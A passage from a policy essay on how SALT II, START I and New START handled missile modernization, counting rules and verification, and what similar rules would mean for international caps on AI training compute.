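In June 1985 Reagan announced that the United States would keep observing the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed similar restraint and corrected its violations. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed this as a public relations gesture and denied that a second new type existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. The Soviet Union then deployed the missile. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said officials had long expected this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. By June 1986 the United States had counted 72 of the missiles, all on trucks, which made them harder to find and destroy.

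The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if both countries had ratified it. The dispute over the SS-25's characteristics helped end the treaty's numerical limits. In the spring of 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would exceed them, and cited the missile and the encryption of telemetry as Soviet violations.

The new-type charge was one of several reasons. The administration accused the Soviet Union of other violations, and the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* put the Soviet force at least 250 above the ceiling of 2,250. The United States was also nearing the limits on MIRVs, because each new Trident submarine added missiles that counted towards them. But the new-type charge mattered particularly to the treaty's opponents. A group of senators listed it first among the most dangerous violations in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to the President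 From Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations*.

Pike and Rich (1984) of the Federation of American Scientists distrusted the politics of these charges from the start, believing that Senate conservatives had demanded the 1984 report partly to show that the United States should set arms control aside and build more weapons. They may well be right, but the senators' motives don't affect whether the SS-25 weighed too much.

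### Whether the rule restrained modernization

Earle later called the restriction on new types "only a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted. The negotiating record supports him, because the final rule let each side build the land-based missile it most wanted and did not restrict new submarine missiles. By 1986 the United States was also developing a second new land-based missile, the single-warhead Midgetman, which officials said was legal because it was still far from a flight test. Within seven years of signing a treaty that allowed each country one new ICBM, both had two deployed or under development.

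A defender of the rule could answer that there would have been more new types without it. The Soviet Union had deployed several new ICBMs in the decade before 1978, and after 1979 it tested one declared new type and one disputed one. The rule also gave Soviet designers a reason to keep the SS-25 close to the SS-13 in any property the Americans could measure well. This defense is hard to test, because nobody can say how many other missiles the Soviet Union would have built without the treaty. The rule probably discouraged a few marginal projects, but it's unlikely to have kept either side from building a missile that its leaders considered important.

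The limits on warheads per missile seem to have worked better. The American government's report *Soviet noncompliance* lists seven headings under SALT II, including the SS-25, the total number of launchers, the Backfire bomber and encryption, but none concerns existing missiles with too many warheads. The Soviet Union may not have wanted to add more, but the rule was also easier to apply because the negotiators had written the maximum for each MIRVed missile into the treaty. They never wrote in a figure for the throw-weight of the SS-13.

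## START and New START: modernization within numerical limits

Whether a missile was new mattered much less under START I, the next treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on July 31, 1991. It let each side build new missiles but limited how many weapons each could deploy and the total weight its missiles could deliver. It also ended the argument over the SS-25 without resolving who had been right. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists lists the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types.

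### The ceilings and the timetable

The treaty gave each side seven years to reduce its forces to the final limits, with two intermediate steps. The table compares the limits with the forces each side had in September 1990, using figures from the US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. The years are counted from December 1994, when the treaty took effect.

| | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Limit after 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
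|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 0 | 308 | No limit | No limit | 154 |
| Total throw-weight (metric tons) | 2,361 | 6,626 | No limit | No limit | 3,600 |

The steps meant that neither side had to disarm far ahead of the other. In a separate exchange of letters, the Soviet Union promised to eliminate at least 22 heavy ICBM launchers a year, enough to cut its total from 308 to 154 in seven years. The treaty also capped warheads at 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs.

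The warheads in this table are units of account, not a count of physical warheads. Each missile counted as a fixed number of warheads set for its type, whatever it actually carried. Bombers counted for less than they could carry, because the negotiators were more worried about ballistic missiles, which arrive within about half an hour and can be used in a surprise attack. The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each but could carry up to 20, and the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight but could carry up to 16. This left room for about 1,500 uncounted warheads on each side.

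### One permission and 29 paragraphs of prohibitions

Article V begins by allowing each side to modernize and replace its weapons except where the treaty forbids it. The American commentary describes this as the standard principle that a treaty permits whatever it doesn't prohibit, so the sentence mostly offers reassurance. The other 29 paragraphs of the article contain the restrictions. The most important ones forbade each side to:

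- build or test new types of heavy ICBM, or make existing ones heavier or able to carry more
- put heavy ICBMs on mobile launchers, or build heavy missiles for submarines
- put more than ten warheads on any missile, or more than the treaty counted for its type
- develop ways to reload launchers quickly after firing
- put long-range ballistic missiles on surface ships or aircraft, or nuclear weapons in orbit

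START I defined a heavy missile as one with a launch weight above 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. Both figures came from Soviet data on the SS-19, which a gap in SALT I had allowed. The SS-19 thus set the upper limit for light missiles.

Several prohibitions covered weapons that nobody had built yet, and most of these came from SALT II. A weapon is easier to ban before a government has spent money on it and an armed service depends on it. The ban on new heavy ICBMs was harder to get because the Soviet Union already had 308 heavy missiles. It could keep and refurbish half of them but could not develop a successor.

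### What counted as a new type

The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines a new type as a missile that differs from every type already declared in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant in any stage
- launch weight, by 10% or more
- the length of the first stage, or of the whole missile without its front section, by 10% or more
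- the diameter of the first stage, by 5% or more
- throw-weight, by an increase of 21% or more, together with a change of at least 5% in the length of the first stage

START I let a country develop as many new types of light missile as it liked, whereas SALT II had allowed only one and set 5% margins for changes to existing ones. START I's definition of a new type determined how the other side would count and inspect the missiles.

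Under SALT II, a country that had used up its allowance wanted its next missile to qualify as an existing type, but under START I it might want the missile to qualify as new. START I didn't let a country raise the number of warheads counted for an existing type, and let it lower that number only within strict limits. For example, a country whose missile counted as three warheads couldn't add three more to it. It could instead build a missile with a first stage 10% longer, test it with six warheads, and count six for each one it deployed. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the required differences were meant to ensure that a missile went through serious engineering and flight testing before it qualified as new.

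A country that introduced a new type of missile had to exhibit it so that inspectors could check its declared measurements, and had to give notice of two flight tests before the missile began to count towards the main limits. If the missile was mobile, its launcher had to look different from older ones. If the country claimed that the missile was new because of its launch weight, the other side could have both the old and the new missile weighed. The two sides later agreed on how to do the weighing, according to a list published by the U.S. Department of Defense.

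A new missile could remain a prototype, and not count towards the main limits, for up to 20 flight tests as long as it was not deployed. This let engineers change or abandon a design before it counted. The American Small ICBM, the Midgetman of the SALT II dispute, was a prototype when the treaty was signed.

START I also made it much easier to check these measurements. Its database recorded a throw-weight for every existing type, which SALT II had not done. Each side had to broadcast its flight-test data without encryption and hand over the recordings, though it could withhold data from up to eleven tests a year. American analysts could therefore have settled an argument like the one about the SS-25 largely from shared records.

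### Counting the warheads on a missile that doesn't exist yet

The negotiators wrote the number of warheads for existing missiles into the database. They couldn't do this for future missiles, so they agreed to count each new type as having the largest number of warheads it had carried in any flight test, including simulated releases.

A country could exploit this rule by testing a large missile with only two warheads, deploying hundreds of them, and adding more warheads in a crisis. To prevent this, the treaty set a minimum based on the missile's throw-weight:

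**Minimum count = (0.4 × throw-weight) ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down**

The American commentary on the treaty gives the example of a new missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and warheads that weigh 100 kilograms each. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, or 4.4 times the weight of one warhead, so the missile counts as at least four warheads. It counts as four even if its owner tests it with only two, but as six if its owner tests it with six. A force of 100 such missiles tested with two warheads each would use up 400 of the 6,000 warheads allowed.

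The 40% figure was a compromise. In modern missiles, warheads make up about half of the throw-weight, and the rest goes to fuel, guidance and the device that releases the warheads. The Soviet Union argued that some of its designs were less efficient and insisted on a lower percentage so that the rule would never count warheads a missile couldn't carry. At 50%, the missile in the example would have counted as carrying at least five warheads.

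Better technology could raise the minimum. If engineers halved the weight of the warhead to 50 kilograms before the missile was deployed, the rule would give a minimum of eight warheads. But once the treaty had assigned a number to a type of missile, the owner couldn't raise that number. The owner also couldn't test the missile with a lighter warhead or a higher throw-weight if that would have raised the minimum.

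The 40% rule was less certain for missiles with a fundamentally new front section, because the two governments would have to agree on whether it applied. Until they did, only the number tested would count. The negotiators limited the risk by allowing each side no more than two such missiles while the treaty was in force.

### A limit on what all the missiles could carry

A limit on the number of missiles gives designers a reason to make each one larger. START I countered this by limiting the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 metric tons:

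**(number of missiles of type 1 × throw-weight of type 1) + (the same for every other type) ≤ 3,600 tons**

Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles with a throw-weight of 3.6 tons each, which puts it exactly at the limit on total throw-weight. It can still raise the throw-weight of every missile to 4 tons, but then it can keep only 900 of them. Because improving the missiles in this way reduces the number allowed, the limit on total throw-weight is the closest equivalent in these treaties to a limit on effective compute.

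A total like this is useful only if each side measures honestly, and a country could understate a missile's throw-weight by testing it with a light load. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* describes the safeguards against this. The owner of a new missile had to demonstrate a throw-weight at least as great as the missile could theoretically deliver to 11,000 kilometers for an ICBM, or 9,500 kilometers for a submarine-launched missile. Dead weight released near the end of powered flight also counted, because a country could otherwise have used it to practice carrying a heavier load.

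The throw-weight of an existing missile type could grow by up to 21%. If a country at the limit on total throw-weight had increased the throw-weight of every missile by 20%, it would have had to retire a sixth of its missiles.

The rules had two weaknesses. The owner of a new missile did the calculation itself, though using agreed assumptions. If the other side disputed the result, the owner's figure applied until the treaty's commission resolved the matter, and the owner could deploy the missile in the meantime. Like the commission under SALT II, this one could act only if both governments agreed. But the other side now had flight data to support its case.

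Under the limit, the Soviet Union had to cut its throw-weight by 46%, while the United States could have increased its own by 52%. This gave Washington much of what Vance had sought in 1977.

Throw-weight measures only weight, so it doesn't capture every improvement. If engineers make warheads a fifth lighter, a missile with the same throw-weight can carry 25% more of them. The separate limit on warheads would still stop a country from deploying more than 6,000, but neither limit covered accuracy.

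### New START's simpler limits

START I expired in December 2009. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its replacement, New START, in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. The text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* sets three limits for each side, which both had to meet within seven years:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
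- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

The third limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill. Within these limits, each side could choose its own mix of forces.

Article V of New START again permits modernization and replacement. Its three paragraphs contain one specific ban, on using missile silos for missile defense interceptors or interceptor launchers for offensive missiles. The treaty does not limit throw-weight, set separate limits for heavy or mobile missiles, or ban new heavy ICBMs. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) attributes the simpler limits partly to less concern about Cold War theories of stability and partly to an American wish for flexibility in its own forces. Omitting these restrictions probably seemed a small concession in 2010, since relations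 were fairly good and neither government expected a rush to build larger missiles.

New START also changed the counting rules. Each missile counted as the number of warheads actually on it, and each bomber counted as one. This brought the count closer to the real number of warheads on missiles, but it removed the protection that START I's fixed counts and 40% rule had provided against adding warheads later. A missile built for three warheads but carrying only one now counted as one, so a country with 400 such missiles could stay well within the limit and keep the ability to add 800 warheads.

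Inspectors checked the declared numbers by sampling. Up to ten times a year, they could visit a base, receive a list of the warheads on each missile there, and choose one missile to examine. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% had extra warheads, the chance would have been about 10%. Small violations could easily have escaped notice in any one year, but they would have brought little military advantage.

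### Russia's new weapons

New START distinguishes between a new type and a new kind of weapon. A new type is a new missile or bomber that fits one of the treaty's existing definitions, and it counts towards the limits automatically. A new kind is a long-range weapon that fits none of them. Either government could bring up a new kind for discussion in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a government whose weapon was in dispute only had to try to resolve the dispute, and could deploy the weapon in the meantime. START I had a similar procedure.

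In March 2018 Vladimir Putin announced several new weapons, which showed how much depended on this distinction.

| Weapon | What it is | How New START applied |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | A heavy ICBM intended to replace the SS-18 | A new type, which would count like any other ICBM |
| Avangard | A maneuverable glider launched by an ICBM | Counted with the missile that carried it |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead | Outside the definitions, so at most a subject for the commission |
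| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile launched from the ground | Outside the definitions, so at most a subject for the commission |

START I would have banned Russia's Sarmat missile as a new heavy ICBM. New START dropped that ban, so Russia could build Sarmat as long as its total forces stayed within 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads.

Avangard could have caused more trouble, because START I had defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, and a glider like Avangard may not do that. In 1991, the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* noted that such gliders might be considered a new kind of weapon, depending on their design. The question lost most of its importance when Russia mounted Avangard on the SS-19, a missile New START already covered. Russia showed the system to American inspectors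 in November 2019 and put it into service the next month.

Russia accepted that New START covered Sarmat and Avangard, but not Poseidon or Burevestnik. This reading was reasonable, because the treaty limited ballistic missiles and bombers, and Poseidon and Burevestnik are neither. The United States could complain in the treaty's commission, but it couldn't make Russia count the two weapons or delay them.

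American officials disagreed about how much this mattered. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2019 two Trump administration officials raised concerns about the new weapons, Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, also thought the new weapons could eventually become a threat. But he said the treaty still served American interests because it limited most Russian forces and let the United States see them. Some experts wanted to extend the treaty and use the extra time to negotiate over the new weapons, most of which they didn't expect to enter service until the late 2020s. Others wanted to refuse an extension unless Russia agreed to count those weapons under it.

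The first group had the better argument while the treaty lasted. A few exotic weapons added little to an arsenal of 1,550 deployed warheads, and letting the treaty lapse would have removed the limits on those warheads without restricting the exotic weapons. But the critics had found a defect in the treaty. A rule that covers only listed kinds of weapon gives a government a reason to invest in unlisted ones, and the right to raise a concern is a weak remedy if the other side can just disagree.

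### The price of ratification

The promise to modernize US nuclear weapons helped New START win Senate approval. The Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty, so the Obama administration needed Republican support. Several Republicans, led by Jon Kyl of Arizona, argued that the country could safely accept lower numbers only if it renewed its aging weapons and the laboratories and factories that maintained them. The administration responded with a plan to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex.

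The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. Its resolution required the president to certify that he intended to modernize or replace all three parts of the nuclear force (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers). If funding fell short of the plan, he had to report how he would deal with the gap. Kyl voted against the treaty anyway. In the first full budget after ratification, Congress was trying to reduce the deficit and provided less money than the plan called for.

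Supporters of disarmament could fairly object that a treaty meant to reduce nuclear weapons had committed the country to building a new generation of them. The administration's defenders could answer, also fairly, that much of the equipment dated from the Cold War and would have needed replacing anyway. The bargain gave later presidents and members of Congress a reason to treat modernization as part of the agreement, even though the treaty's text only permits it.

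### Fewer weapons, but newer ones

The two treaties accompanied a very large reduction in warheads. In 1990, each side had more than 10,000 under START I's counting rules. New START's limit of 1,550 was more than 80% lower, although its counting rules were different. Both sides met START I's limits, as the preamble to New START records, and met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline.

START I and New START allowed both countries to replace old weapons with better ones, except for the heavy missiles that START I banned. Comparing the missiles listed in the two treaties shows that Russia added three types between 1991 and 2010: the RS-12M2, the RS-24 and the submarine-launched RSM-56. The United States added none and instead refurbished the Minuteman III and Trident II. It has since begun work on a new ICBM, missile submarine and bomber.

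Better weapons can make reductions less meaningful, which is a serious objection to a cut of 20% or 50% but a much weaker one to a cut of more than 80%. Suppose one warhead has a 50% chance of destroying a missile silo. A planner who wants to be about 94% sure of destroying it needs four warheads. If better accuracy raises the chance to 80%, two warheads give 96%, so a country could give up half its warheads and still threaten as many silos. To offset a cut of more than 80%, accuracy would have to improve enough to make one warhead as effective as more than five were before.

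Another criticism, made by opponents of New START in 2010, is that Russia was likely to reduce its forces with or without a treaty. The early years of START I give this view some support. By December 1996, five years before the deadline, the United States had cut its missiles and bombers to 1,607, completing 99% of the required reduction, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Russia and the other former Soviet states had cut theirs to 1,760, completing 82%. Governments that move so far ahead of schedule probably aren't acting only because a treaty requires it. The Cold War had ended, and Russia could no longer afford the Soviet arsenal.

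The treaties still made the reductions harder to reverse and let each government see what weapons the other had, which lower budgets could not do. Each side had to destroy or convert launchers under agreed procedures before they stopped counting toward the limits. Without inspections and shared data, American planners would have had to guess how many warheads Russian missiles carried, and they might have kept more of their own in case the guess was wrong. This effect is hard to measure, but it was the main reason Hyten and others gave for keeping New START when relations had become hostile.

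Verification ended before the treaty did. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the treaty went without them for almost six years, more than a third of its life. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped providing data, though it said it would respect the numerical limits. The United States withheld its own data in response.

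### After February 2026

New START could be extended only once, for up to five years, and Joe Biden and Putin used that extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Its limits no longer bind either country, and neither has a right under it to inspect the other's forces or receive data about them. When the treaty expired, Donald Trump called for a new and modernized treaty instead of an extension.

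Both countries can now add weapons faster than they could build new missiles, because New START let them keep missiles that carried fewer warheads than they were designed for. Either side could load stored warheads onto missiles it has already deployed. An informal promise to stay at 1,550 deployed warheads would be hard to check, since satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries.

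## What a modernization allowance would mean for AI training

The START treaties and SALT II suggest three ways an AI agreement could treat better training methods. It could cap FLOP without restricting methods, much as New START left missile designs unrestricted. It could allow each country one new kind of model at a time, as SALT II did with ICBMs. Or it could count better methods against a fixed allowance, as START I did by limiting total throw-weight.

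In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) says START is perhaps the existing agreement most similar to a cap on training computation. Finke makes this comparison in general terms and focuses mainly on how such agreements end. The three rules described here are inferences from the treaty texts, not published proposals.

### Three rules

A START rule would forbid any training run above, say, 10^24 FLOP and let developers use any algorithms and data below that. It is a constant nominal cap, so the effective compute it permits grows by a factor of g each year. Finke likewise argues that caps in general don't pause AI, because data and algorithms keep improving. Plan A reverses the START rule by holding software back while computing power grows. An arms treaty modeled on Plan A would freeze missile designs and let each side build more missiles every year.

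A SALT II rule would let each country train one new model family every five years, with no more FLOP than the largest existing model. Every other model would have to stay within set margins of an existing family. None of the usual cap policies works this way. Effective compute would hardly change between new families, but each new family could use all the improvements discovered since the last one. At g = 3, five years of improvements multiply effective compute by 243. In the long run, effective compute would grow as fast as under a constant cap, but in a few enormous steps, which people who worry about compute overhang want to avoid.

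The SALT II rule has a political problem too. The American government could choose the MX as its one new missile because it owned the whole missile force. With AI, it would have to decide which company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, could train the country's only new model family for five years. It's hard to imagine the other companies accepting this unless the government merged their efforts into one project.

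The throw-weight rule caps effective compute directly:

**F × a ≤ E₀**

F is the FLOP used in a run, a is how many times more efficient the developer's methods are than an agreed reference method, and E₀ is the cap. If E₀ is 10^24, a developer using the reference method may use up to 10^24 FLOP, and one whose methods are four times as efficient may use up to 2.5 × 10^23. This is a falling cap, but it falls separately for each developer and only when that developer's methods improve, so nobody has to forecast g. A closer copy of START I would limit the total of F × a over all of a country's runs. The parties would then also need to limit each run, because otherwise a country could use its whole allowance to train one model.

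A May 2024 version of California's Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill that the governor later vetoed, contained a similar rule. It covered models trained with enough computation to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024 (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). This works like an effective-compute threshold, though Pistillo and Villalobos don't call it that, and it would have triggered safety duties rather than a ban. The final bill used a plain figure of 10^26 FLOP and a cost of more than $100 million.

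| Rule | What developers declare | What inspectors measure | What inspectors need to see | Equivalent cap policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | Their chips, and the FLOP of each large run | Operations performed | Chips and usage records | Constant nominal cap |
| SALT II | The family each model belongs to, and which family is new | Differences from values recorded in the agreement | Weights, code, data and test results | None; effective compute stays level, then jumps |
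| Throw-weight | The FLOP and the full training method | Efficiency compared with the reference method | Code and data, plus chips for test runs | Falling nominal cap |

Inspectors could begin enforcing a START rule with tools that already exist. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and usage records as ready for this purpose. Nvidia's H100 chips also have built-in counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two other ways to audit a declared run: repeating parts of it and requiring a cryptographic proof of what the chips did.

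All of these tools show what a developer ran, but a throw-weight rule also depends on how good the method was. To measure that, inspectors would have to train small models with both the developer's method and the reference method, then compare the FLOP each needed to reach the same score. Small runs can badly understate the gain, as they did for the transformer in the MIT experiments. START I dealt with a similar problem by making a missile's owner demonstrate at least the throw-weight that the missile could deliver in theory, but no known theory gives the corresponding figure for a training method.

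### Four hard cases

| Case | START rule | SALT II rule | Throw-weight rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model distilled from a permitted one | Legal, unless the count includes the teacher | Far outside the size margins, though it may do nothing new | Legal if its measured effective compute is below the cap |
| A long additional training stage on an old model | Legal unless the stages add up to more than the cap | Same design, so arguably the same family | The improvement counts towards the cap |
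| A new architecture at equal FLOP | Legal | A new family, even if it performs no better | Illegal at the cap if the architecture is more efficient |
| The same code with better data | Legal | The same family, unless the margins cover data | Illegal at the cap if the data makes training more efficient |

Under a START rule, whether a distilled model is legal depends on what the parties count. The European Commission leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos think regulators should account for savings of up to about tenfold. With a tenfold adjustment, a student trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^24 and break a cap of 10^24. But tenfold is the top of their range, and they also show data in which the best distilled models needed 60% less computation than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving. By that measure, the same student would count as 5 × 10^23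 and be legal.

The New York State Legislature's original bill, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, took a simpler approach by classing a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The amended law dropped that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A cap with such a clause would stop developers from distilling the big models that predate the agreement, but it would also ban many small, harmless models.

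An AI treaty modeled on SALT II could exempt smaller copies of existing models, much as SALT II let a country remove warheads from a missile without counting the result as the one new type it was allowed. However, Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related technique called kickstarting, in which a student model learns from a teacher model and may go on to surpass it. The exemption would have to end once the student surpassed the teacher, so inspectors would need to test what the models can do as well as check their size.

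Published limits on additional training of an old model vary widely. Scher and colleagues would ban additional training above 10^23 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards a reporting threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties when it uses more than a third of the original training computation. The table shows how much additional training each limit would permit if an agreement used it as a ban.

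| Limit | Old model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Old model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (10^23 FLOP) | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos (15%) | 4.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| European Commission (one third) | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

A percentage allowance is a poor choice for a ban because it permits the most additional training on the largest old models, which are the most worrying to improve. The 15% figure also rests on the view that fine-tuning rarely adds general abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos mention an exception, a method that greatly improved a model using 0.1% to 1% of its original computation. Reasoning training has since become a much bigger exception.

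A SALT II rule would work especially badly in this case. Additional training doesn't change a model's size or architecture, so the owner could call the result a modernized version of the old model, as the Soviet Union did with the SS-25. The Commission's definition of a model would support that claim. The Commission treats everything a company does after starting a large pre-training run as development of the same model, because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. This approach makes sense for keeping a company's duties in force, but in a SALT II rule it would let a company keep improving one "model" forever.

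A new architecture is simpler to classify. Under a throw-weight rule, if a developer adopted an advance as large as the transformer, which brought an estimated 7.2-fold gain, its limit would fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^23. A SALT II rule would treat a new architecture like a change of propellant, and adopting one would use up the country's allowance, so companies would avoid unfamiliar designs unless they expected a large gain. The MIRI draft is stricter than any of the three rules because it would bar a new architecture from monitored runs until officials added it to a list of approved techniques.

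Better training data is like better missile accuracy, which SALT II's definition of a new type of missile left out. With better data, the same code could run for the same number of operations and produce a much better model. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to covering this. It lists data curation and generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and it requires developers to show officials all of the training data before a monitored run. But nobody can read trillions of words and judge how good the resulting model will be, so officials would have to train test models on the data.

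The Commission's counting rules include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards, but exclude the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP to generate data and 5 × 10^23 to train on it. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP with these rules, the model would be illegal if the developer kept the data private, but apparently legal if it published the data first.

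### Counterparts of length, weight and propellant

A model's parameters, training tokens and FLOP are the obvious counterparts of a missile's length, diameter and weight. Architecture could correspond to propellant, and pre-training and post-training to rocket stages. Inspectors with access to a declared model could record most of these more precisely than American analysts measured the SS-13.

These properties are a much weaker guide to what a model can do than to what a missile can do. A missile that is 5% longer and 5% wider has 16% more volume, and physics limits how much more it can carry, but a model can keep the same number of parameters, tokens and FLOP while better methods triple its effective compute within a year.

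What a 5% margin would mean depends on the property. For parameters it would be easy to check and would restrain very little. For FLOP it would be smaller than the 30% error that the Commission accepts in companies' estimates, though exact records could reduce that error. It would also be too small to matter. Pistillo and Villalobos use a published scaling law in which

**loss is proportional to C^(−0.15)**

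where C is training computation. They calculate that 14.4% more computation lowers loss by 2%, which they take as the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably distinguish from noise. By the same formula, 5% more computation lowers loss by only 0.7%.

A 5% margin on effective compute would equal only 16 days of algorithmic progress at g = 3, or 10 days at g = 6, and no existing test could measure a difference that small. A 5% margin on loss would be much looser, allowing about 41% more computation, or nearly four months of progress at g = 3.

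Percentages make even less sense for capability indices. On the index in Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, Anthropic's best unreleased model scores just under 4% higher than Fable 5.2, so a 5% margin would class it as a modified Fable 5.2. The percentage also depends on where the makers of the index put zero. If they added 1,000 points to every score, GPT-4o and o3 would be within 2% of each other.

The parties could use a larger margin, such as a factor of two in effective compute, which inspectors might be able to detect. But at g = 3, ordinary progress would exceed that margin in less than eight months. After that, any developer using the latest methods would have a new family, even if no one had made a notable discovery.

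A list of permitted changes would probably work better than a percentage. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, officials approve a set of small modifications before a run begins, and the developer reports any that it makes. A rule modeled on SALT II could likewise define a model family by listing the changes that keep a model within it. Someone would have to maintain the list and judge each new technique, so the rule would be less simple than a numerical margin.

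### Where the comparison breaks down

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, lists several differences between AI and the subjects of earlier treaties. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most AI. More powerful AI is more useful as well as more dangerous, and people don't yet agree that it is dangerous. The money at stake is also far greater than in the 1987 ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scher compares the market for those chemicals, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares a market's size with a company's share value, but the gap would be huge by any measure.

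Three technical differences that aren't on Scher's list matter more for a modernization rule. They follow from the treaty records and from research on algorithms.

A new missile must be flight-tested before anyone can rely on it, and other countries can watch the tests, as American analysts did with the SS-25. By contrast, based on Barnett's figure for the compute used in the experiments that introduced the transformer, a single H100 running at half its peak speed could repeat them in less than a day. Satellite images would not show such an experiment, and even an inspector standing beside the chip might not realize the experiment was important.

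Hidden chips make this worse, because a secret laboratory would need only a few to test ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

The second difference is that improvements can spread faster in AI than in missiles. A country that designs a better missile still has to build each one. The Soviet Union took about three years to get from the first SS-25 test to a few dozen deployed missiles. A better algorithm can go into every new training run, including those in other countries, as soon as someone shares the code. A trained model is just as easy to copy. Unlike START, which limited how many good missiles each side could have, a training cap doesn't limit how many copies of a good model anyone can run.

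The difference in size may be the most damaging to the comparison. START I allowed an existing type of missile to gain up to 21% in throw-weight. At g = 3, training methods become that much more efficient in about nine weeks. Over 15 years, the time START I was in force, they would become about 14 million times as efficient. Progress surely can't stay that fast for so long, but the comparison fails well before then. Cutting warheads by a factor of five was a great achievement for arms control because missiles didn't become five times as effective in the meantime. If governments cut permitted training FLOP by a factor of five, better methods would make up for it in about 18 months at g = 3, or 11 months at g = 6.

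A few extra warheads hardly mattered under New START, but Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, an AI agreement can't tolerate the small amount of cheating that arms treaties survived.

### In defense of the comparison

Some authors still find the nuclear comparison useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear weapons policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. But it is about military AI, so it gives only general support for borrowing nuclear treaty rules for AI training. Scher makes the more modest claim that the treaties show governments have done similar things before, and he warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be routine.

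*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should control advanced chips as they control enriched uranium. Both are physical and hard to make, and the amount of computation helps determine a model's abilities much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. This is a good defense of counting FLOP. But the paper also says that algorithms and data are intangible and harder to control than chips. A modernization rule has to account for better algorithms making each FLOP about three times as useful every year, and the uranium comparison doesn't help with that because a kilogram of uranium doesn't improve in the same way.

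Finke points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited measurable properties of warships, such as displacement and gun diameter. The treaty is a useful precedent for writing rules about future technology because its limits applied to ships that nobody had designed yet. However, Finke notes that several countries broke the treaty or its spirit before Japan gave notice that it would leave.

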